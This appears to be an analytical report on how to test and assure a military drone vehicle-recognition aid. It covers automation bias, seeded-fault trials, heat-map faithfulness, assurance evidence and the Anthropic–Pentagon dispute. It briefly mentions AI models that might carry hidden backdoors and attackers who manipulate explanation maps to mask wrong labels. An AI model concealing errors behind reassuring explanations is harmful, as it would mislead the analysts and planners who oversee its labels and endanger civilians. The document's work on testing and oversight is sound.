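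The estimated probability that people would switch their answer after AI advice was 20% for those with the least knowledge and experience of AI, peaked at 25% among those with somewhat more, and fell to 16% for those with the most. People with a little knowledge may be the most easily swayed, in which case a short familiarisation course could make analysts rely on the aid more without making them better at judging it. However, Horowitz and Kahn did not assign people to training, so something else about the better-informed participants may explain the difference. Switching is also not always a mistake, because someone who is guessing has good reason to take advice, and participants averaged 2.65 correct answers on the five practice questions, close to the 2.5 expected by chance.

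*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports a repeat of the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. The cadets were compared with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. They switched to wrong AI advice in 3.9% of the easier trials, compared with 9.0% for the public. The paper describes the results as the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population.

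Those percentages are shares of all trials, including those in which the advice was right. Kahn and colleagues estimate that when the advice was wrong, cadets followed it 8.3% of the time and the public 18.2%, after adjusting for differences such as age and practice scores. The choice of denominator more than doubles the apparent error rate, so comparing two studies requires checking which denominator each uses.

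The reported rates of rejecting correct advice were almost equal, at 44.4% for cadets and 45.1% for the public, but they are hard to interpret. According to the paper, the rates cover only trials in which the advice contradicted the participant's first answer. However, the cadet rate is based on 516 trials, close to the roughly 524 that the design would produce if every easier trial with AI advice counted. The cadets' rejections therefore probably include many cases in which their first answer was already right and they had nothing to change.

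Military training may explain the cadets' caution, but so may their greater skill at the task (they scored 77% in practice, against the public's 52%) or the three years between the two surveys. The cadets were also student volunteers, so their results may not apply to experienced analysts working night shifts.

Neither aircraft experiment included explanations, so they measure how people treat advice alone. They also show that a description of the adviser can easily change how people treat its advice. Cadets switched in 8.5% of trials when told that the adviser had undergone extensive testing, and in 4.6% when told that testing was still under way. Both advisers were wrong equally often, and the cadets had no way to know this, yet the researchers call this sensitivity a sign of good calibration. A reassuring but unfaithful heat map might affect analysts in the same way.

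Kahn and colleagues also cite a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, which found that the most effective designs against automation bias make people think critically about an output and verify it independently. Explanations that are simplistic or demand a lot of mental effort can make misplaced trust more likely, especially among people who know little about AI. No published trial appears to have tested whether serving analysts catch more of a recogniser's errors with a heat map than without one.

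### What the Patriot crews lacked in 2003

During the invasion of Iraq, American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, a British Tornado on 23 March 2003 and a US Navy F/A-18 on 2 April, killing three airmen. Horowitz and Kahn attribute the losses partly to failures in Patriot's automated tracking and in its Identification Friend or Foe system, which sends an aircraft a radio signal and checks for a coded reply. They also blame an organisational practice of defaulting to the automated settings.

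The British inquiry into the first loss found that Patriot had classified the descending Tornado as an anti-radiation missile coming straight at the battery. The aircraft did not reply to the identification query, and the crew had about a minute to decide. They did not know how easily the system could make this mistake. Its criteria covered missiles from all over the world and were far too broad for the threat from Iraq. The crew's training had focused on recognising threats, not on spotting false alarms. The battery's own communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew also lacked a full picture of the aircraft around them.

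Patriot could easily have given a faithful explanation, because people had written its criteria by hand. The explanation might have been that the object was descending towards the battery and had not identified itself. Both were true of the Tornado, and a crew trained to trust the system would probably have taken them as confirmation. Also listing other possibilities that fit these facts, such as a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder, might have raised some doubt, but the crew would still have needed someone to ask and time to ask.

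An explanation could have helped even less in the F/A-18 case. Patriot had reported a ballistic missile that did not exist, so a faithful explanation of why the false track looked like a missile would have accurately described bad data. A link to other radars and to the flight plans of returning aircraft would have given both crews evidence of what was actually in the air.

Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, examine Army and Navy air-defence incidents alongside accidents involving Teslas and airliners, and recommend changes to training, design and procedures. Making crews more sceptical also has risks. *What is Human in Judgment?* treats the USS Vincennes's downing of an Iranian airliner as a case of people rejecting correct information from their system.

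### How many errors a trial needs

A programme office that wants evidence about its own analysts has to run its own trial. The U.S. Department of Defense requires operational testers to evaluate people and AI together, but in a small trial they can easily miss a useful effect or mistake chance for one.

The analysts in one group would work with heat maps and those in the other without. If *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two groups' true catch rates, the number of wrong labels needed in each group is approximately

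*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)².

The 1.96 comes from a two-sided 5% test, which would give a false positive one time in twenty if the maps had no effect. The 0.84 sets the trial's power, its chance of detecting the improvement if it is real, at 80%. For a rise from 60% to 70%, the formula gives 7.85 × (0.24 + 0.21) / 0.01, or about 353 wrong labels per group. Only 2% of the aid's labels are wrong, so each group would have to review about 17,650 ordinary labels to see 353 wrong ones.

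| Catch rate with heat maps (60% without) | Wrong labels per group | Ordinary labels per group |
|---|---|---|
| 65% | 1,468 | 73,400 |
| 70% | 353 | 17,650 |
| 80% | 78 | 3,900 |

At 100 vehicles an hour, each group would need more than 176 hours to view 17,650 labels. Detecting an improvement half as large would take roughly four times as long. A trial therefore has to include seeded faults, which here are labels that testers know are wrong and place among the right ones.

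By the same formula, testers also need about 2,316 correct labels per group to detect whether the maps raise false rejections from 1% to 2%. Adding the 353 wrong labels makes 2,669 cases per group, of which 13% are wrong. If testers seeded errors in half the cases, as the aircraft experiments did, they would need only 706 cases per group to include 353 wrong labels, but they could easily miss a doubling of false rejections.

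### How seeding changes behaviour

People miss more of what they are looking for when it is rare. In a 2005 study by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, people searching for tools in cluttered images missed 7% of them when half the images contained one, and 30% when only one image in a hundred did. An analyst in a trial where 13% of the labels are wrong will soon start to expect errors, and may catch a far larger share of them than on an ordinary shift where 2% are wrong.

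People also make more automation-bias errors with an aid that is consistently very accurate than with one whose accuracy varies, according to a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera that Kahn and colleagues cite. The advice given to the cadets was wrong about half the time, so their 8.3% rate of following wrong advice may be much lower than it would be with an aid they had learned to trust.

Seeding could also obscure how much the maps help on a normal shift. Suspicious analysts might read every map carefully, whereas they would normally ignore most of them. To check, testers could run part of the trial at a 13% error rate and part at 5%, and see whether the benefit shrinks as errors become rarer. They could also hide a few known errors in routine work over several months, provided somebody removes them before they reach patrol planners.

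The seeded errors have to be mistakes the aid actually made. If a tester simply changes a correct label from "civilian" to "military", the network's map for that vehicle may obviously not fit the new label, and analysts will catch an error that the aid would never make. Archived video of vehicles whose identity is known is a better source. At a 2% error rate, running the aid on 17,650 such vehicles should yield about 353 real mistakes, each with the map the network produced for it. Analysts then have to view only the selected cases. But the archive has to resemble the intended theatre, and if the contractor trained the network on the same video, the aid will make fewer mistakes on it, and those may be unusual.

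### Why repeated cases are not independent

The figure of 353 assumes that each wrong label is a separate test. In practice, one analyst would judge many of them, and a careful analyst will catch most while a tired one misses most. If each analyst judges *m* wrong labels, and ρ measures how alike one person's results are (from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical), the number of wrong labels needed grows by a factor of

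1 + (*m* − 1)ρ.

With 20 wrong labels per analyst and an invented ρ of 0.2, the factor is 4.8. Each group then needs about 1,694 wrong labels and 85 analysts, compared with 18 analysts in the simple calculation. Increasing the number of wrong labels per analyst to 100 would only reduce the requirement to 74 analysts per group.

Treating repeated answers from the same person as independent makes evidence look stronger than it is. In the West Point study, the difference between cadets and the public was significant well beyond the 0.1% level in a test that treated every trial as independent. When Kahn and colleagues allowed for the repeated answers, the difference was still significant, but only at the 5% level.

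Few programmes could spare 170 analysts. Fewer would be needed if each analyst worked both with and without heat maps, on different vehicles, because each person's general alertness would then affect both results. Half should start with the maps and half without, since people may carry over what they learned from the maps about the aid's weaknesses.

The vehicles also need to vary. If all the analysts judge the same 20 wrong labels, and the map happens to be revealing for five of them, the trial could show a convincing improvement that depends on those five vehicles.

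## What evidence would justify fielding

A trial with 170 analysts is justified only if the programme wants assurance credit for showing them heat maps. Other uses of the same maps need far less evidence. In *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems*, Kapusta, Jin and colleagues (2025), most of whom worked in the Pentagon's chief AI office, build assurance cases for defence AI around explicit claims and treat explainability as one way to control a risk. They leave the choice of risk assessment methods to the developer. The pass marks in the next three tables are proposals for the drone aid and do not come from any standard.

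### A debugging aid with no credit

Heat maps need the least evidence when the contractor's developers check them for signs of a fault, repair any faults they find and send the finished network through all six flight trials. The safety argument then has to show only that the maps did not weaken the other evidence.

| Claim | Evidence | Proposed pass mark | What present methods can supply |
|---|---|---|---|
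| The maps respond to what the network has learned | Faithfulness: compare maps before and after replacing the weights with random numbers | Clearly different maps | Available now; Grad-CAM's maps changed in the 2018 tests |
| Nobody dropped a test because of the maps | Test records for the network that flies | Six trials out of six | Ordinary record-keeping |
| No script used the maps to alter training | Code review | No such script | Ordinary code review |
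| None | Seeded faults, operator trials, robustness tests, independent assessor | None | Not needed |

The trials are meant to catch problems that a developer missed because the explanation maps looked clean, so all six must use the final version of the network.

### Test evidence in place of a trial

Suppose two of the six trials take place over dry ground, and the contractor wants to cancel both because the heat maps highlight the vehicles. The maps can replace those trials only if they are about as good at detecting a network that relies on mud, so the programme first has to know how well the trials detect one.

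Suppose a trial tests the aid on 100 independent vehicles, and the aid fails if it mislabels six or more. A sound network that mislabels 2% of vehicles would fail by chance 1.5% of the time. A network that relies on mud, and mislabels 10% of vehicles on dry ground, would pass a trial there 5.8% of the time. Heat maps that miss no more than 5% of such networks are therefore roughly as good at catching them as one trial.

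Two trials are much harder for heat maps to match. If the trials' errors were independent, a faulty network would pass both only 0.3% of the time. Showing that heat maps do as well would require testing them on about 900 seeded faults without a miss. It would be more realistic to fly one dry-ground trial and use heat maps in place of the other.

| Claim | Evidence | Proposed pass mark | What present methods can supply |
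|---|---|---|---|
| The maps reflect the network's computation | Faithfulness: random weights, and pixel deletion with at least two kinds of replacement | Maps change with the weights and beat random order every time | The tests exist, but their results depend heavily on the replacement |
| The maps expose reliance on the ground | Seeded faults: networks trained to rely on mud, shadow, haze or camera marks | 59 found out of 59 | Best for visible cues that testers already suspect; poor for blur |
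| The maps clear sound networks | Maps from networks known not to rely on the ground | 29 cleared out of 29, which excludes a false-alarm rate above 10% | Doubtful; sound networks' maps also highlighted planted cues |
| People read the maps correctly | Operator trial: testers judge each network without knowing which are faulty | The two counts above must come from these judgements | Feasible now |
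| The maps work in field conditions | Robustness: repeat the judgements with haze, low light and the aircraft's own hardware | The same two counts | Feasible, but drone results are hard to find |
| The contractor did not choose the test | Independence: an outside assessor picks the faults and keeps them secret | No contact with the contractor about the faults until scoring ends | Depends on access to training data and code |

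The assessor also has to confirm that each planted fault took effect, for example by swapping muddy ground for dry and counting how many labels change. The thresholds that Adebayo and colleagues used to tell faulty networks from sound ones would work here. The faults also have to vary, because testing 59 networks that all rely on the same brown mud is close to running a single test.

The package needs 88 networks. If each takes six hours to train, training them all on one machine would take 22 days. Once the assessor's time is added, a contractor may well decide that flying the trial is cheaper. The flight would also expose faults unrelated to the background, such as glare on a dusty windscreen, so even a perfect score should count only towards the claim about the ground.

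### The safeguard that makes analyst review count

The argument that relies most on explanations is that the aid can stay at index 2 because an analyst with a heat map will stop its mistakes. An analyst held to the 10% failure limit at IEC 61508's lowest integrity level must catch at least 90% of wrong labels.

| Claim | Evidence | Proposed pass mark | What present methods can supply |
|---|---|---|---|
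| The map exposes labels that depend on the background | Faithfulness and seeded faults, plus index 1 analysis of the map software | 299 found out of 299, which excludes a miss rate above 1% | Nothing published comes close |
| Analysts with maps stop wrong labels | Operator trial using the aid's real mistakes, at close to their normal frequency | Exclude a miss rate above 10% with 95% confidence | The trial is feasible; published results for serving analysts are hard to find |
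| Analysts keep right labels | The same trial, with correct labels | False rejections rise by less than one percentage point | Feasible, but needs thousands of correct labels |
| An enemy cannot turn the maps against the analyst | Robustness: a team tries to produce wrong labels with reassuring maps | No success in four weeks of attempts | Attackers can already manipulate explanations |
| Nobody with a stake in the result scored it | Independence: an assessor outside both the contractor and the programme office | Reports directly to the official who accepts the risk | Possible if the contract gives access |

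The trial needs 29 wrong labels to exclude a miss rate above 10% if analysts miss none, 61 if they miss two and 103 if they miss five. These figures assume that a different analyst judges each wrong label. If each analyst judges ten, and each analyst's results are as similar to one another as in the earlier operator example, the requirement of 103 rises to roughly 290 wrong labels, judged by 29 analysts.

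That trial is manageable, but the drone aid would probably fail it. An analyst who catches 70% of wrong labels misses 30%, three times the proposed limit. If the aid failed, the programme would have to rate it at index 1 or find another safeguard.

### What ten points on the catch rate are worth

Heat maps that raise the catch rate for wrong labels from 60% to 70% would count as a success in most user studies. If 2% of all labels are wrong, that improvement reduces the share of labels that are wrong and still reach planners from 0.8% (2% × 0.4) to 0.6% (2% × 0.3). Other ways to spend the money can reduce it as much or more.

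| Change to the drone aid | Wrong labels in 10,000 | Share stopped | Passed to planners |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 200 | 60% | 80 (0.8%) |
| Heat maps raise the analyst's catch rate | 200 | 70% | 60 (0.6%) |
| Better network, 1.5% of labels wrong | 150 | 60% | 60 (0.6%) |
| Better network, 1% of labels wrong | 100 | 60% | 40 (0.4%) |
| Second sensor stops half of what the analyst misses | 200 | 80% | 40 (0.4%) |
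| Second sensor and the better network with 1% wrong | 100 | 80% | 20 (0.2%) |

The rows for a better network assume that analysts will still catch 60% of its mistakes, which may not be true. If retraining removes 50 wrong labels that analysts would have caught anyway, 150 remain and 80 still reach the planners, the same number as before. A programme should therefore count the wrong labels that analysts miss.

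A second sensor has a similar weakness if dust blinds it along with the camera. Even so, it needs to stop only a quarter of the labels the analyst misses to equal the heat maps, and its value does not depend on a theory of how the network works. The sensor will cost more and add weight. Heat maps cost little once the software exists, so a programme might reasonably use both and claim credit only for the sensor.

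### Evidence that expires

An assurance case describes the aid as it was when the evidence was gathered. Kapusta and colleagues want systems revalidated at intervals or after particular events, and would declare a system assured only on condition that this work continues. Defence schedules make this difficult. *Software-Defined Defence* (Sofia, Mendez and colleagues, 2026), a German white paper, describes a "lifecycle paradox" in which armed forces buy platforms over decades while the AI models on board have to change within days or hours.

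Policy adds to the pressure. In its AI strategy, the Pentagon ordered its AI office to have vendors' latest models in use within 30 days of public release (Department of War, 2026). The order concerns frontier models, so it would affect the planning assistant more than the vehicle recogniser. If the recogniser did change every 30 days, training for the seeded-fault test would take 22 of them, leaving eight days before the next version made the result out of date. Using four machines would cut the training to less than a week, but somebody would still have to judge the maps every month.

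Not every change invalidates everything. These are again proposals:

| Change | Evidence to repeat | Evidence that may stand |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining | Accuracy trials; random-weight test; seeded faults planted with the new training data and settings | Operator trial, if mistakes are of the same kinds and no rarer |
| Compression for field hardware | Both versions on the same frames; a sample of seeded faults after compression | Operator trial, if labels and maps match |
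| New terrain or season | Accuracy trials there; seeded faults using local cues such as snow or sand; operator trial if the vehicles are unfamiliar | Random-weight test |
| Newly discovered deception | Accuracy and operator trials with the disguise; attempts to vary it | Random-weight test, until the network changes |
| New colours or screen layout | Operator trial | Accuracy trials and tests of the underlying scores |
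| New analysts or shorter training | Operator trial | Everything else |

The first row includes the condition "no rarer" because people miss more of what they seldom see. If a network makes half as many mistakes, analysts may catch a smaller share of them.

Engineers may compress a network to fit it onto a drone's processor, for example by storing each weight in 8 bits instead of 32. The rounding can change the label on a borderline image. The processor may also be unable to calculate the gradients that Grad-CAM needs to produce a heat map. The ground station would then have to produce the map with the uncompressed network, so the analyst would see a label from one network and an explanation of another. If both versions gave the same labels on 2,995 randomly chosen frames, that would exclude a disagreement rate above 0.1% with 95% confidence. In service, the ground station could hide the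 map whenever the two labels differ.

A team that reuses old results as evidence for a new version has to know everything those results depend on. Under the rules in *Reusing Assurance Evidence in AI Pipelines* (Mukhopadhyay and Nalla, 2026), a stored result may count for a new release only if an authorised person or program has signed it, it is recent enough, it records a pass, and it matches the current test rules, intended use and version of every declared input. For a heat map, the inputs include the model's weights, the layer that Grad-CAM reads and the software that resizes the video.

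The method fails if somebody forgets to declare an input. Mukhopadhyay and Nalla replayed 38,083 changes to 714 public AI projects. Reusing results according to the declared inputs avoided 83.4% of the processing, but in 3.3% of changes the method reused a result whose code or settings had changed. The problem affected 31% of the projects, and evaluation steps were the most exposed. When they had software trace the code that each step imports, the share fell to 0.4%, and the projects still avoided 81.6% of the processing. The study did not cover defence programmes, and tracing cannot find every input, but it gives up so little of the saving that a programme office could require it in a contract.

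Nobody can schedule a test for a deception the enemy has not used yet, so the programme has to watch for signs of one. Staff could regularly check the aid's labels for 100 randomly chosen vehicles by other means and suspend the aid if six or more are wrong, the same rule as in the dry-ground trial. They should also investigate any sudden rise in disagreements with a second sensor. Once the enemy has a working disguise, staff should not rely on the maps until the repeated tests are complete.

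For each label, the log kept for investigators should hold the original frame, the score, the map as the analyst saw it, and the versions of the network and map software. It should also record the analyst's first impression, how long the map was open, the final decision and any reading from a second sensor. At 2 megabytes per label and 100 labels an hour, a year of continuous flying produces less than two terabytes of logs. The programme must keep every fielded version of the network, with hardware that can run it. A simple check is to try to reproduce ten old labels and their maps each quarter. The archive will also supply real mistakes for the next operator trial.

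### Who can produce the evidence

Flight trials require only a working aid. RISE and the blanking test can be run on a sealed product, but Grad-CAM and the random-weight test require access to the model's weights. Training new networks with planted faults also requires the training data and code, which contractors are often least willing to hand over.

Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) write in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* that insiders who assess a system may have a conflict of interest, while outsiders may lack information they need. They define a third party as someone outside the teams that design, develop and deploy the system. That would exclude the contractor and also the programme office, which has a schedule to keep. Their assurance method has only early support, from trials on a document-tagging tool and a housing-assistance tool and interviews with six experts,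 and they did not test it on a military system.

The contractor could place the weights, data and training code in a secure facility where the assessor can use but not copy them. The buyer has to negotiate this access before signing the contract, while it still has other bidders. The Department of War's AI strategy requires suppliers to document their interfaces well enough for a third party to integrate components without the main contractor's help. An assessor could use such interfaces to attach test software, but the requirement doesn't mention weights or training data.

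Britain has begun to test suppliers' models side by side in its AI Model Arena. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Launching the AI Model Arena*, published in November 2025, the Arena can assess up to 100 models at once for performance, reliability, robustness and security. A ministry spokesperson told DSEI Gateway that every supplier is given the same problem and that the assessment is automatic. The Arena sorts candidates before more thorough testing, and explanation is not one of the four categories it assesses.

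The UK Ministry of Defence's *DDAITF/008 Computer Vision Capability*, an Arena competition that opened in September 2026, resembles the drone aid. It seeks military object detection for autonomous drones that operate in swarms. Suppliers had until 11 October to show their models' performance, and the ministry planned a second stage with users later that month and a third in early 2027. According to the notice, the ministry will judge models on results rather than written proposals. The notice contains no requirement for explanations.

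That approach suits an automatic test and could still reveal whether a model relies on mud. The Arena could show each model the same trucks on wet and dry ground and count how many labels change, without requiring suppliers to hand over their models' weights.

Time may be a tighter constraint than access. Since April 2026 the ministry has sent software and AI purchases through a three-month fast lane, down from an average of 6.5 years, according to CSIS's *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era*. Three months is enough to train and judge 88 networks, but probably not to recruit 170 analysts.

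### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

In early 2026 Anthropic and the Pentagon, its largest military customer, fell out over whether Claude was reliable enough for a particular use, and over who should decide. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude models since 2024. In late 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow any lawful use. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans.

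On 26 February, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, set out the company's position in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026), which called frontier AI "simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons". He supported partly autonomous weapons and accepted that fully autonomous ones might later prove critical to national defence. He said Anthropic had offered to work with the Pentagon on making the systems more reliable, but the Pentagon had not accepted. The company's objection to surveillance rested mainly on civil liberties.

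The Pentagon held that a supplier should not limit lawful military operations. In a post on 27 February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth demanded "full, unrestricted access to Anthropic's models for every LAWFUL purpose" and announced that the company was a supply-chain risk. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) reproduces the post and a memorandum by Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. Michael warned that the department would be running a "black box controlled by a hostile party", possibly with hidden biases or backdoors. He also objected that Anthropic's leaders had suggested officials could call the company in real time to ask for an exception to its restrictions.

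The two sides were closer on reliability than their language suggests. Hegseth told Anthropic on 24 February that its concerns were "understandable" but refused to give any supplier a veto, by an account that neither side disputed in court. The Pentagon has also said it does not intend to use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*.

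Courts have so far reached different results under different laws. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in California granted Anthropic judgment on most of its claims, finding that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for criticising it. The government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026) defended the Pentagon, arguing that the judge gave too little weight to the uncertainty a supplier creates by reserving control over lawful uses.

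A federal appeals court in Washington was already considering a designation under a separate supply-chain law. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reported that, at the hearing in May, Judge Gregory Katsas worried that the model was unpredictable and Judge Neomi Rao called it "a fundamental black box". Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson called the designation "a spectacular overreach". The court upheld the designation on 25 September, with Henderson dissenting. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) called the ruling a victory for the Pentagon.

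On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed the case as ongoing in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expected the full court to agree. The request still appeared undecided on 20 November.

Large models are opaque whoever supplies them, so opacity is a weak reason to exclude only Anthropic and a good reason to test every supplier. Amodei's statement gives neither a failure rate nor a rate that would be low enough. If the parties had agreed on a maximum acceptable rate of wrong engagements, they could have argued about test results, though they would still have disagreed about a supplier's right to refuse.

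### Public evidence on systems in service

According to undisputed facts in litigation before the US District Court for the Northern District of California, cloud providers and the Pentagon test the security of each new Claude model and evaluate it independently before it enters operational use. They give it prompts that resemble real tasks and compare its behaviour with baselines and human responses. Anthropic does not run or supervise the evaluation and cannot see the Pentagon's prompts. Once deployed, the model does not change, and Anthropic cannot alter it or shut it down.

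This is behavioural testing, and the testers have no obvious reason to favour the supplier. The court describes it without mentioning written reasoning or readings of the network's internals. Amodei lists operational planning among Claude's military uses, which makes Claude a real counterpart to the planning assistant. These documents do not show how often Claude's reasoning omits what drove a recommendation.

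The British documents on the Arena don't report any results for explanation methods either. Perhaps the most detailed public account of why a fielded system misidentified a target is still the British inquiry into the Patriot battery that shot down a Tornado in 2003. That inquiry took place after the aircraft's crew had been killed, and the rules it explained had been written by hand.

None of these documents contains a faithfulness score for a system in service, a miss rate on seeded faults, or a comparison of its operators with and without explanations. Such results may exist in classified files or contractors' records, but the drone aid's programme office can't cite those, so it would have to produce its own results.

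### Fielding sooner in wartime

The Department of War's AI strategy makes the strongest official case for moving faster. It treats military AI as a race and rates moving too slowly as more dangerous than "imperfect alignment". A board that meets monthly can waive requirements that are not in law. Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* reports that Hegseth has described barriers to testing and approval as "operational risks".

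Delay leads to more deaths if analysts do worse without the aid. Suppose that analysts misidentify 2% of vehicles without the aid and 0.8% with a sound one. With 36,000 vehicles a month, waiting a month would mean 432 extra misidentifications. But the aid might fail in the new theatre. If it mislabels 10% of vehicles there and analysts catch 60% of those mistakes, 4% of vehicles would still be misidentified, which is 720 more a month than without the aid. If all errors count equally, fielding at once gives fewer expected errors as long as the chance of such a failure is below 37.5%.

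If the chance of failure starts at 37.5%, passing the 100-vehicle trial in the new theatre lowers it to 3.4%. Confirming the identity of 100 vehicles might take a week, and if the aid is sound, that delay would lead to about 100 misidentifications it could have prevented. The wartime argument is therefore strong against a year of trials but weak against a week of them. It also depends on someone having measured how well analysts do without the aid.

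Urgency is no reason to trust an untested explanation. A commander may have to accept less evidence, but giving heat maps credit for trials that nobody flew would only hide how little there is. Early fielding is easier to defend with limits such as these:

- The labels help to plan surveillance, and the software blocks their export to targeting systems.
- Nobody plans a strike on a vehicle until a source that does not use the network has identified it.
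- Approval covers one district, one season and one version of the network, and lapses after 60 days.
- Staff confirm 100 randomly chosen vehicles every fortnight, and six wrong labels suspend the approval.
- The heat maps earn no credit and stay off the analysts' screens until an operator trial shows that they help.

The rule about a separate source matters most because it provides the kind of independent mechanism that MIL-STD-882E's category 3 requires, and it still protects the truck driver if the network fails.

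Where possible, the programme should build the limits into the software. Anthropic restricted military use only by contract, and had no technical means to enforce the restrictions or see how the Pentagon used its model. A contractor in the same position could not tell whether tired headquarters staff had begun passing the drone aid's labels straight to a strike cell. With an expiry date, a named official must at least look at the logs and the fortnightly counts before the aid is used again.
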